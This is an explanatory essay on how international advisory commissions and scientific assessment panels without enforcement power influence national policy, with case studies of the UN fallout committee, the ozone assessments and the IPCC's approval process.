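# International technology commissions without enforcement power and their effect on national policy

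## What an advisory body is and how its influence can be judged

An international advisory body is a commission, panel or committee that can recommend a course of action to states but cannot bind, inspect or punish them. Since 1946, when the United Nations set up its Atomic Energy Commission, governments and international organisations have created many such bodies to advise on dangerous or far-reaching technologies. Their subjects have included nuclear weapons, radiation, ozone-depleting chemicals, large dams, gene editing and artificial intelligence. Some of their advice has become national law, but much of it has had no detectable effect.

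An advisory body has no power to inspect states or refer them for sanctions, and a government that ignores its advice breaks no law. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, is a treaty body with inspectors. Under agreements that states have signed, they visit nuclear sites, measure the material there and compare it with what the state has declared. If the two do not match, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

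### Four kinds of body

A *commission of eminent persons* is a temporary group of well-known people who serve in a personal capacity, report on a policy problem and then dissolve. The best-known example is Gro Harlem Brundtland's World Commission on Environment and Development, which reported in 1987. An *assessment panel* is a body of scientists that periodically summarises existing research for governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI is meant to. A *standing technical committee* is permanent and issues detailed standards or limits that national regulators may copy. For example, the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends limits on radiation doses. A *governmental expert group* is made up of specialists appointed by governments, often rival ones, to seek agreement on a technical or legal question.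 The UN has convened several on how states should behave in cyberspace.

Independent commissioners speak for themselves, so they can recommend measures well beyond what governments would accept, but no government has to support the result. Experts in a governmental group usually work under instructions from their governments. They agree less often, but when they do, their governments have in effect agreed as well.

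### How advice becomes national policy

Advice can reach national policy by supplying facts that rival governments both accept. This is hard to do. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) point out in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* that many scholars of international relations expect officials to distrust science from abroad, on the assumption that other governments use information to gain an advantage. Officials are less suspicious of a joint assessment if their own country's scientists helped to write it.

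The simplest way an advisory body can influence national policy is by producing work that regulators copy. A regulator who needs a limit for a chemical or a dose of radiation can use a figure that a standing committee has already worked out, and save years of work. Governments can also negotiate a text through their experts and then hold one another to it, or officials can pick up a new idea that changes what they think their country wants. Finally, in outside enforcement, another institution, such as a trade court, a lender or one that keeps a blacklist, puts pressure on governments to follow a non-binding standard. The advisory body gains no powers, but governments have a stronger reason to follow its standard.

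Several of these routes involve *soft law*, written international rules that governments expect one another to follow although no law obliges them to. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, place it on a spectrum between binding treaties and purely political statements. They include non-binding rules that shape how states interpret their binding obligations, and promises that create expectations about future conduct. One of their examples is the Basel accord on how much capital banks should hold. A borderline case is SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty that the United States signed but never ratified. President Reagan announced that the United States would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides complied for several years.

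Guzman and Meyer offer four reasons why states negotiate a text and then declare it non-binding. First, states may only need to settle on a common rule, such as a shared technical format, that nobody gains by departing from. Second, they may want to limit the damage from a breach. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation and may suffer retaliation, and its partners gain nothing from either, so a weaker commitment can leave everyone better off even if more states break it. Third, states may be unsure whether today's rule will suit them later, and soft law lets some of them change course first and lead the others to follow. This reason applies particularly well to fast-changing technologies. Fourth, states may let a tribunal or an international organisation interpret a binding rule. The interpretation binds nobody, except perhaps the parties to a dispute, but it changes what every state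 under the rule expects of the others, including states that never agreed to the interpretation.

A scientific summary is not soft law by this definition because it contains no rule. A commission's recommendation is not soft law either until states take it up in some form.

### Evans on commissions of eminent persons

Commissions of eminent persons are less studied than their fame would suggest. The publisher of *International Commissions and the Power of Ideas* (Thakur, Cooper and English, 2005) still described them as "under-analyzed". Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, later tried to survey them all in *Commission Diplomacy* (2013). He counted more than thirty commissions after Brundtland's, with over five hundred commissioners and panellists in total. His table for 1960 to 2010 has 36 entries, only a handful of which concern a technology. Most deal with development, war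 or UN reform.

Evans sets four tests of success:

- Did the commission bring about specific action, or at least an agenda that governments took up?
- Did it change the terms of the debate?
- Did it raise attention to a neglected problem?
- Did it add to knowledge?

He doubts that any commission has passed them all, and he finds fewer clear cases of specific action than one might expect. A UN panel under Lakhdar Brahimi changed peacekeeping practice after 2000. The Pearson Commission of 1969 can claim to have originated the target that rich countries give 0.7 per cent of their national product in aid, which governments now accept at least as an aspiration. Two commissions under the economist Jeffrey Sachs produced a vast number of practical proposals on the UN's development goals, but governments took up few of them.

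Some of the four tests are easier to pass than others. Any commission with a large enough budget can add to knowledge. The Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict produced ten books and over thirty other reports, but Evans doubts that it was ever focused enough to change what governments did. Changed language is also weak evidence if nothing else changes. A reviewer of the Thakur volume in the Canadian magazine Policy Options objected that an upbeat verdict goes too far when people discuss an issue differently but practice on the ground stays the same.

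Evans groups the reasons some commissions succeed under task, process and context. He argues that the task should be narrow and the audience known. He sat on a task force on "global public goods" whose members struggled to define the term, and it was never clear who would read their report. The 1995 Commission on Global Governance made proposals on almost everything. Buitelaar and Ponzio, in *Mobilizing Smart Coalitions and Negotiating Global Governance Reform*, found that governments carried out very few of these proposals, but they trace the UN's Global Compact with business to one of them.

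Evans recommends twelve to fifteen members, about two years, wide consultation, and a chair who resists vague compromise wording. He wants proposals to be both adventurous and achievable. He also wants sceptics among the members, because a commission that cannot resolve its internal disagreements is unlikely to resolve those of others. As evidence, he cites Australia's Canberra Commission of 1996, which included people who had long doubted that abolishing nuclear weapons was possible or desirable. He judges that it had more impact than the like-minded commission on weapons of mass destruction that Hans Blix led a decade later. Evans also recommends promoting a report after it is published. After a nuclear commission that he co-chaired reported in 2009, one of its chairs visited some forty countries in six months to promote the findings before a major treaty conference. By Evans's account,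 the report still had only a limited direct effect on the language that the conference agreed, which suggests that follow-up helps less than its advocates hope when governments have already made up their minds.

Context is mostly timing, which commissioners cannot control. Evans gives little weight to who pays for a commission.

Others with experience of the UN give a similar list. *The Rise of High-Level Panels* (von Einsiedel and Fong, 2017) names unmet demand, balanced membership, quality of the product, management of politics, and follow-up. Edward Luck, a former head of the United Nations Association of the USA, argues in the Thakur volume that commissions too often address the UN when member states must act, and that they leave out American conservatives and legislators, whose consent they will later need. Evans partly concedes this point about Washington.

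Evans is not a neutral judge, because he assembled one of the commissions for his government, co-chaired two and belonged to three more. His criticism of some of them makes his account more believable, but it is still a participant's view of what worked.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Research on scientific assessments has been more systematic. Clark, Mitchell and Cash described a programme lasting several years in which scholars compared environmental assessments on subjects from climate to water. The researchers found that an assessment's success depended on the long process around the report, in which scientists, officials and affected groups gathered data, argued and learned from one another. In almost every case, the report itself was the wrong thing to study. The researchers had first guessed that an assessment succeeds because its science is sound and its report well made,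 but they revised this midway through the programme.

They also concluded that an assessment needs three qualities. It has *salience* if its users think it is relevant to decisions they face, *credibility* if they believe its facts and methods, and *legitimacy* if they regard the process as fair and attentive to their concerns. A minimum of all three appeared to be necessary but not sufficient, and efforts to raise one often lowered another. For instance, organisers may have to choose between the best scientists and less expert people whom a government trusts.

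Because users make these judgements, the same assessment can succeed in one country and fail in another. In the same book, Frank Biermann examined why global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries.

*Introduction*, the opening article of a special journal issue on knowledge and international policy (Haas, 1992), defines an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Members of an ordinary profession may share only the standards and the goal. A group of economists who share a theory of what causes banking crises and believe the state should protect savers from them could be an epistemic community, but economists as a whole are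 not.

In Haas's account, officials who face a problem they do not understand turn to specialists. Some of these specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where they can shape policy in several countries at once. An advisory body may give such a network of specialists a meeting place or a public voice. Haas accepts that power limits their influence. One study in his collection, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that expert agreement could prevail only in areas away from political conflict. Two decades later, Cross (2013) observed in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on the idea had studied only groups of scientists, usually one case at a time.

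### Would the government have acted anyway?

The *attribution problem* is the difficulty of showing that a government acted because of a body's advice and would not have acted otherwise. The "responsibility to protect" illustrates this, though it concerns war, not technology. In 2001 a commission that Evans co-chaired proposed that outside states should step in when a government cannot or will not protect its people from mass atrocities. World leaders endorsed a version of the idea at a UN summit in 2005, and Evans credits this directly to his commission and a later UN panel.

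Buitelaar and Ponzio describe a wider set of influences. The diplomat and scholar Francis Deng and colleagues had published a book on sovereignty as responsibility in 1996. Canada, the commission's sponsor, softened the proposals to win support, and the summit text left out key elements. Evans himself thinks the report would almost certainly have been forgotten if he had not happened to gain a seat on the later panel. The commission clearly supplied the phrase and much of the lobbying, but the massacres in Rwanda and Bosnia had already created demand for a new doctrine. Nobody can say how much each contributed to the outcome.

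Scientific assessments raise the same difficulty. In the environmental volume, Stacy VanDeveer attributed the growing influence of acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe largely to political change in the region, while the assessments themselves had changed much less.

### The reports nobody remembers

Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases people study differ systematically from the ones they overlook. Suppose that ten international reports are famous for having changed national policy, and that nobody knows how many others had no effect. The success rate is 83 per cent if there were twelve reports in all, 10 per cent if there were a hundred, and 1 per cent if there were a thousand. The ten successes prove that influence is possible, and close study may show how it happened, but nobody can estimate how often to expect it without knowing how many reports failed.

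Successful reports alone are also an unreliable guide to the causes of success. Suppose that ten of 100 reports succeeded, and that eight of those ten had a former head of government as chair. If 72 of the 90 failures also had such a chair, then 8 of 80 reports with a famous chair succeeded, as did 2 of 20 without one. Both rates are 10 per cent, so a famous chair made no difference to the success rate. If only nine of the failures had such a chair, the rates are 8 of 17 (about 47 per cent) and 2 of 83 (about 2 per cent), and a famous chair would appear to be a large advantage. Someone who studies only the ten successes cannot tell which case is true.

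Evans's table is useful because it includes failures. It suggests a low success rate, and Evans expects only a small handful of the hopes behind new commissions to come true. He concedes that the table probably has gaps, and obscure commissions are the most likely to be missing. Studies of how policies spread between countries have a similar weakness. Henderson, a researcher at the University of Toronto, notes that they still focus on cases where a government adopted the policy. Influence can also be underestimated, because politicians do not always credit the people whose advice they use.

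### What counts as evidence of influence

There is no standard way to settle such questions. In *Evaluating the Impacts of Global Environmental Assessments*, Alcamo (2017) found no widely accepted way even to compare how assessments perform. Haas advises tracing the experts' activities and contacts with officials, looking for rival explanations, asking which outcomes the experts' influence ruled out, and comparing periods and countries. For claims about national policy, this means looking for four kinds of evidence.

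Timing is the easiest to check. The national decision must come after the advice, and the government must not already have been moving towards it, so the government's earlier position matters as much as the date of the decision. The next test is whether the law, regulation, budget or official statement cites the body's work or reproduces its wording or figures. An unusual number that appears unchanged in a national rule is strong evidence of influence. Officials sometimes invoke expertise to lend legitimacy to a position they already hold, as Löblová (2018) notes in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, so a polite mention in a preamble is not strong evidence.

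Testimony from participants can show what officials read and what they argued about. Commissioners have reason to exaggerate their influence and ministers to play it down, so the most useful testimony goes against the speaker's own interest, as when a minister admits changing a policy because of a report.

Evidence from a comparison country is the hardest to find. Löblová describes expert communities in Poland and the Czech Republic that both wanted the state to adopt formal assessment of whether medical treatments are worth their cost. The Polish experts trained officials, gained influence in the health ministry and persuaded the minister that their method would solve urgent problems, including trouble in complying with an EU directive. The Czech experts failed. Since both countries had an active group, expert effort alone cannot explain the Polish result. Global bodies' reports reach every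 government at once, so there is no country without the advice to use as a comparison. Researchers then have to compare governments that received the same advice and responded differently, and other differences between those governments could also explain their responses.

Of the four kinds of evidence, timing and citation can establish that officials had the advice and used it, but only testimony and comparison can begin to show whether they would have done the same without it.

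## Joint scientific assessment: radioactive fallout and the ozone layer

A government unwilling to give up a weapon or an industrial chemical can often say that nobody yet knows how much harm it does. An assessment panel can weaken this defence in steps. Member states first pool their measurements, so that no government has to take a rival's word. The panel's scientists then agree on one method for estimating harm from them, so that anyone can trace a disagreement about the result to a particular assumption. Finally, they publish a range of estimates they all accept as possible. If even the lowest estimate shows some harm, a government can still argue that the harm is worth bearing, but it can no longer plausibly say that the science is too unsettled to justify action.

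### Why the UN set up a committee on fallout

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Fallout, the radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion, contaminated hundreds of people, including the crew of a Japanese tuna boat. American and Soviet geneticists used the uproar to warn of inherited damage, and campaigning scientists proposed a UN study as a step towards international regulation of tests. *Political Fallout*, by the historian Higuchi, describes how the United States and Britain responded by sponsoring a UN committee themselves, but as a purely technical body, to keep the question of fallout separate from that of a test ban.

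The General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation on 3 December 1955. Fifteen states sent scientists: Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Egypt (by 1958 part of the United Arab Republic), France, India, Japan, Mexico, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States. They included all three countries that then had nuclear weapons, as well as France, which was about to acquire them. The People's Republic of China had no seat at the UN.

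While the committee worked, national assessments from its two main sponsors diverged. In June 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Medical Research Council each published a study of fallout. By Higuchi's account, both were reassuring about genetic damage but disagreed strongly about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bone and may cause cancer. Supporters of arms control in both countries began to demand that their governments suspend nuclear tests as a precaution.

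### How the committee estimated the harm

Most of the committee's data came from a few countries. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 1011th Meeting* (1958) records the American delegate's statement that his country had helped to set up 94 monitoring facilities in 14 countries, analysed some 25,000 samples and supplied about a fifth of the committee's papers. India's delegate complained at the same meeting that the data were "grossly inadequate" for worldwide averages and that countries reported conflicting values for strontium-90. Higuchi argues that the United States and Britain used their greater research capacity to steer the committee towards a reassuring conclusion. Japanese and Soviet scientists resisted, helped by the discovery of highly contaminated rice in Japan.

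The United Nations working paper *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), written by the secretariat with some of the committee's experts, gives the clearest account of the common method. It lists sixteen steps between an explosion and a case of leukaemia. The calculation starts with the amount of strontium-90 that bombs put into the stratosphere each year. The experts assumed that a tenth of the strontium-90 in the stratosphere falls to earth annually, though other estimates ranged from 7 to 20 per cent. They then estimated how much of it reaches food, how much of that stays in bone, and what dose the bone marrow receives.

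Debris from a year of tests keeps falling for decades and harms people long after the tests stop. The experts added up the average radiation dose per person over all future years from one year of tests, and called the total a dose commitment. They then estimated the total harm by multiplying the dose commitment by the world's population and by an assumed number of cases per unit of dose.

For a year of testing at the average rate of 1954 to 1958, the method gave 820 cases of leukaemia if the whole world lived on a milk diet and 4,920 if it lived on a rice diet, compared with 6,800 for a year of natural radiation. The estimates for serious genetic defects varied far more, from 1,140 cases for a year of testing on the mildest biological assumptions to 45,600 on the harshest. The estimate for natural radiation rose by the same factor of forty, from 21,500 to 860,000, so scientists who disagreed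 widely about the number of victims could still agree that fallout caused about 5 per cent as many defects as natural radiation.

All these totals rested on the assumptions that harm is proportional to dose and that even the smallest dose can cause harm. If the body tolerates small doses without injury, the number of leukaemia cases could be far lower, and this method could not be used to estimate it. The experts warned that they could not say how likely any of their figures was, only that existing knowledge did not rule them out. The committee did not have time to accept the paper but published it alongside its own report, which was based on similar assumptions.

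### What the members agreed and what they voted down

The committee finished its report in June 1958, and the UN released it on 10 August. The N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, published the next day, quoted the report's central finding that "even the smallest amounts of radiation" were liable to cause genetic damage and perhaps also to harm the exposed person. The scientists stressed that such effects might take so long to appear that large populations could suffer before anyone identified the cause. They also acknowledged that their estimates might exaggerate the danger.

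The members disagreed on the sentence about nuclear tests. A Soviet draft calling for an immediate end to test explosions lost by ten votes to three. Only Czechoslovakia and the United Arab Republic voted with the Soviet Union, and India and Belgium abstained. An Indian proposal to describe tests as the main source of the current rise in worldwide contamination failed on a tie of five votes to five, with five abstentions. The United States voted for the Indian text, Britain voted against it and the Soviet Union abstained, so the members did not simply vote by bloc.

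The final wording listed ending contamination from weapons explosions and avoiding unnecessary medical and industrial radiation exposure among the steps that would benefit human health. The committee added that decisions about such steps were outside its work. Sweden's delegate later told the General Assembly that the members had quarreled over the committee's mandate but had been unanimous on the science.

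The Soviet Union and the United States drew different conclusions from the science they had agreed on. In the December debate the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, cited a figure from the report of 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within a generation if testing continued. He said the committee had found it imperative to stop testing. The American delegate emphasized the wide margins of uncertainty and the report's usefulness to doctors and safety experts. Both governments then voted to continue the committee's work.

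### From the report to the 1963 treaty

The best evidence that the report affected policy comes from American officials who feared it. In May 1958 Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the UN, warned Washington in a secret State Department cable (*Telegram 1310 From USUN*) that the coming report would increase pressure to suspend tests. He recognised that few of its facts were entirely new and that many came from the American academy's 1956 study, but he worried that the UN's name would give them "world-wide attention and sanction". He also did not expect the uncertainty of the figures to help the United States, since critics would answer that any error should be on the safe side. If the government was moving towards a suspension anyway, he considered it of "overriding importance" to announce this before the report was published.

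Around the same time, Lodge advised officials to stop calling fallout "negligible" because the word had become counter-productive (*Telegram 1259 From USUN*). He had no reason to flatter the committee, so his cables are good evidence that the old argument was losing force. They are weaker evidence about the decisions that followed, because he was predicting pressure, not reporting its effect.

American weapons officials looked for a way to keep testing without the fallout. In May, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the government might announce that its future tests would produce no fallout, as Dulles noted in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958). In July the commissioner Willard Libby and the physicist Edward Teller suggested two alternatives: capping the fallout that each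 superpower could release in a year, or banning fallout beyond the test site and letting everyone test underground. According to a State Department record, they said they wanted to keep public opinion from forcing a complete halt to testing. State Department officials thought the plan was politically insufficient because the West had already proposed suspending all tests.

On 22 August, twelve days after the report's release, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began. The Soviet Union accepted talks, and a moratorium followed that autumn. Higuchi lists the changed understanding of fallout as one cause of the moratorium. But the Soviet Union had put the West under pressure by announcing its own suspension in March, and experts from both sides had just agreed in Geneva on how to detect tests. The timing is equally consistent with the committee's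 influence and with these other causes.

In September 1961 the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing in the atmosphere, and the United States soon followed. Both governments had read the committee's report, but neither treated it as a reason to hold back when they saw a military need. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow, agreeing to end nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could still test underground as long as no radioactive debris crossed their borders. The treaty's stated aims, quoted in the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*, include "an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances".

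UN agencies give the committee much of the credit for the treaty. The UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016) describes the committee's first report as the scientific grounds on which governments negotiated the treaty, and a United Nations anniversary notice of 2006 gives the same credit to the first two reports, of 1958 and 1962. The UN is praising its own committee, and other causes were clearly at work. Fallout was one of four reasons President Kennedy gave Americans for the treaty, according to the JFK Library's *Televised Address on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The others were national security, lower tension and the danger that more countries would acquire the bomb. Higuchi also describes how scientists and residents in places such as Minnesota and Wales measured contamination in their own food between 1958 and 1960. They found unusually high levels in wheat and milk, and officials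 had to admit that their assurances of safety did not have enough scientific basis.

Concern about fallout probably did much to decide which tests the treaty would ban. The treaty's terms are better evidence of this than its date. It exempted underground tests, which a treaty meant only to slow the arms race would have had little reason to do, although the difficulty of monitoring those tests gave negotiators a separate motive. Its terms are also close to what would be expected if the aim was to address the health complaint while restricting military programs as little as possible, and they resemble the second option that Libby and Teller had put forward in 1958. The committee had made concern about fallout harder to dismiss, but so had national academies, local surveys and the accident at Bikini.

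French scientists sat on the committee and France's delegate praised the report, yet France refused to sign the treaty, as did China, which had taken no part in the committee. Both went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. In 1963 both still had an arsenal to develop, whereas the three signatories had already run hundreds of tests and knew how to continue underground. France and the United States had the same scientific findings, but stopping atmospheric tests would have hindered France's weapons program much more. Higuchi sees a slower influence even on France and China, since the idea that fallout was unacceptable added to international pressure on them to stop. No country that has declared itself a nuclear power since then has tested in the atmosphere.

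### The ozone assessments, 1977 to 1988

The ozone layer is a region of the stratosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Many countries had to act to stop the damage, because CFCs mix throughout the atmosphere wherever people release them.

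The UN Environment Programme set up a committee in 1977 to coordinate research and review the science. For several years its reviews had little visible effect on policy. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before any strong international assessment existed, and the European Community capped production capacity at a level that still let its factories produce more. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. By 1984 its estimate had fallen to between 2 and 4 per cent, which gave manufacturers a reasonable case for waiting for better science.

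In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate in research but did not limit any chemical. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted others to ban CFC spray cans, while the European Community had wanted a cap on production capacity, so each side was asking the other to copy its existing policy.

For the next, more ambitious assessment, NASA, the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and several other agencies brought together about 150 scientists to produce one joint review in place of competing national ones. The scientists reported in three volumes in 1986 that the amount of the two main CFCs in the atmosphere had nearly doubled in ten years. Their models projected that emissions at the 1980 rate would destroy about 9 per cent of the ozone layer by the second half of the twenty-first century, and that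 growing emissions would destroy more. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), credits the assessment and a group of American officials who knew how to use it with helping to break the deadlock. In September 1986 the main American industry group dropped its opposition to international limits on the growth of CFCs. A few months later the United States called for a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent.

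The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century. It also required a new assessment at least every four years, so that governments could tighten the limits as knowledge improved. The Soviet Union obtained a clause that let it include factories already under construction in its baseline, and developing countries received ten extra years to comply.

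The protocol's negotiators relied on model predictions when they agreed to halve CFC use. Nobody had yet shown that the chemicals had destroyed ozone over populated regions. British scientists had reported the ozone hole, a severe loss over Antarctica each spring, in May 1985. The negotiators set it aside because nobody had established its cause, although the protocol is often described as a response to it.

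In March 1988 a NASA-led international panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent since 1969. It also concluded that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. These findings led DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, to reverse its position. Earlier that month the company had told American senators that the evidence did not justify ending production, but within two weeks of the report it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

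### Substitutes and the fund for developing countries

By 1989 most industrial governments accepted that CFCs were dangerous and were asking how quickly they could stop using them. The parties to the protocol appointed a technology panel to answer this, with separate groups for refrigeration, foams, solvents, spray cans and fire extinguishers. Many of its members were engineers from the companies that used the chemicals. The panel concluded that countries could cut the use of the five CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000.

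Before the assessment, governments had to rely largely on manufacturers, who had an interest in saying that substitutes were distant or expensive. The panel's engineers could report what already worked. Electronics companies, for example, had thought one CFC indispensable for cleaning circuit boards, but found that they could use water or solvents made from citrus peel, or change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. Parson argues that companies sent good people to the panel because they learned there how others had solved the same problems. The assessment thus helped spread the substitutes it described.

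In London in June 1990 the parties agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000. The panel was only partly responsible for that date. The European Community, which had resisted deep cuts three years earlier, had accepted it in March 1989, before the panel reported. But the panel's findings made it much harder for other governments to reject the date as unrealistic.

China needed more than scientific and engineering advice to join the Montreal Protocol. It used few CFCs per person, but it planned to provide hundreds of millions of people with refrigerators, which could have cancelled much of the reduction elsewhere. Chinese officials argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay for the solution, and in 1989 they called for an international fund. The London meeting created one to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Donors promised 160 million dollars over three years,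 with another 80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

China had access to the assessments before the fund was available, so the fund is the more likely cause of its decision to join. The protocol also restricted CFC trade with countries outside it, which made staying out less attractive. The technology panel helped indirectly, because countries had to know what the substitutes were before they could negotiate the extra cost of using them.

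### Did the United States need the assessments?

Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), and Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), doubt that advice explains much of the ozone success. They point to the American government's calculation of costs and benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States 21 billion dollars and bring benefits of 3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits to the United States would have been 1,373 billion dollars for the same cost. On these figures, a body with no power to compel anyone would have succeeded because it asked the leading government to do what was already in its interest.

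The agency published this analysis in 1988, after the United States had signed, so the exact figures cannot have driven the decision. But the objection still holds, because the president's Council of Economic Advisers had reached a similar conclusion during the negotiations in 1987, and its support helped to defeat opponents within the Reagan administration.

Parson's account of the assessments suggests that self-interest and scientific advice are compatible explanations, because the government needed the advice to work out where its interest lay. Nobody can put a value on the skin cancers that a treaty will prevent without first estimating how much ozone would otherwise disappear, and that estimate came from the atmospheric science that the joint assessments had reviewed. Without an accepted prediction of ozone loss, the treaty's benefits would have been left out of the calculation or disputed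 endlessly.

This reply is logically sound, but it proves less than it seems to. For the United States, the benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the costs, so the case for a ban did not depend on a precise or internationally agreed estimate. A ban would have been justified even if the prediction had been wrong by a factor of ten. American scientists had also led much of the research, and the government could probably have obtained an adequate estimate from its own national academy and from NASA.

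The joint assessments probably mattered more in Europe. Europe had always had an interest in protecting the ozone layer, since Europeans are as vulnerable to skin cancer as Americans, yet the European Community resisted deep cuts for most of the 1980s, partly to protect its chemical exporters. An American estimate alone could not overcome the suspicion that Washington was serving its own chemical industry. That suspicion was harder to sustain against the 1986 assessment because European scientists had helped write it.

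## The climate panel and three governments

Governments were much more involved in assessing climate science from the start than in assessing the ozone layer, where scientists did not need governments to approve their wording. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, a year after the Montreal Protocol. Independent scientists had already begun calling for cuts in greenhouse gases, and officials in the Reagan administration preferred a body in which governments would have a say over the experts' conclusions.

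The panel now has 195 member states. Hundreds of unpaid scientists read and summarise thousands of published papers for it. The panel does no research of its own, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) explains. One working group covers the physical science of climate, a second the impacts of climate change and how people can adapt, and a third mitigation, meaning ways to cut emissions. In *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate publication Carbon Brief, Keating (2026) quotes the panel's rule that reports should be "neutral with respect to policy". Authors can estimate how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause, but they do not tell governments how much to emit.

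### How the panel writes a report

Governments first elect the panel's bureau of leading scientists and agree on an outline for each report. Governments and accredited observer organisations nominate authors, and the bureau chooses among them. Delegates already argue at the outline stage. *Governmental Approval*, a study from Cambridge University Press, describes how oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change.

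The authors then draft the report without government supervision. The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* normally allows outside experts eight weeks to review the first draft. Governments and experts comment on the second draft. In a third round, governments comment on the summary for policymakers, a short version that most officials read instead of the full report.

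Finally, government delegates and authors meet for about a week to approve the summary *line by line*. The chair presents one sentence at a time, delegates propose changes, and the meeting moves on only when no government objects. Authors can refuse a change their chapters do not support. Delegates often have little time to prepare because, according to *Politics of Approval*, the final draft may reach them only a day or even an hour before the session opens.

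Governments accept the full report as a whole rather than going through it in this way. The IPCC (2021) defines acceptance to mean that the chapters give a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of the subject. Authors may then change the chapters only to correct small errors or to make them consistent with the approved summary.

A full assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, but the last one took nearly eight. The panel completed its six assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023.

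### What approval commits a government to

In Madrid in November 1995, delegates spent much of a session on one sentence about whether people were already changing the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted any firm statement, but the delegates and authors eventually agreed that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023) records that in March 2023 governments approved a summary that opened with the statement that human activities "have unequivocally caused global warming". Saudi Arabia approved that sentence too, so its negotiators could hardly tell a later climate conference that the cause of warming was an open question.

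A government can still distance itself from a summary it has approved. In October 2018 the panel finished a special report on the effects of warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The American delegation accepted the text but stated that acceptance did not imply endorsement of the findings. Two months later, at UN climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and offered only to "note" it. None of them tried to show that the report was wrong. Approval makes it awkward for a government to contest the science, but the government can still refuse to act on it.

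### What delegates take out

The best-documented loss came in Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved the summary on mitigation. The draft included graphs that divided countries into four income groups and showed that most of the growth in emissions since 2000 had come from upper-middle-income countries such as China. The climate convention of 1992 sorts countries differently, into industrial states with special duties and everyone else. Developing countries, including China, feared that the income groups would be used in the negotiations for the Paris Agreement to justify giving them new obligations. Because any government could block the summary, the authors had to remove the graphs.

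Robert Stavins, an American economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that delegates had also cut almost three quarters of the summary's text on his subject, removing whatever made any single government uncomfortable. Other authors were less critical of the deletions. Navroz Dubash and two colleagues argued in *Science* that no way of grouping countries is neutral, and that delegates were right to notice what a graph by income would suggest about who should act. The income groups were still accurate, and the panel published them in the full report and its technical summary, but governments kept them out of the only text they approved.

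Approval can also damage the panel's credibility among people who distrust it. After the Madrid session, the lead author of one chapter revised it to address reviewers' comments and match the agreed summary, as the rules required. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the panel in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting its own review process. The revisions were legitimate, but critics can easily attack a procedure in which scientists edit a chapter after meeting diplomats.

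### The dispute over the next reports

Since January 2024, governments have failed at six consecutive sessions to agree on when the three working groups should finish their next reports. Many want all three reports before late 2028, when the Paris Agreement's second "global stocktake" ends. This formal review of collective progress is meant to guide the next national targets. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October session in Addis Ababa names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal of the governments that want the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later. The Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026) reported that China also argued for 2029.

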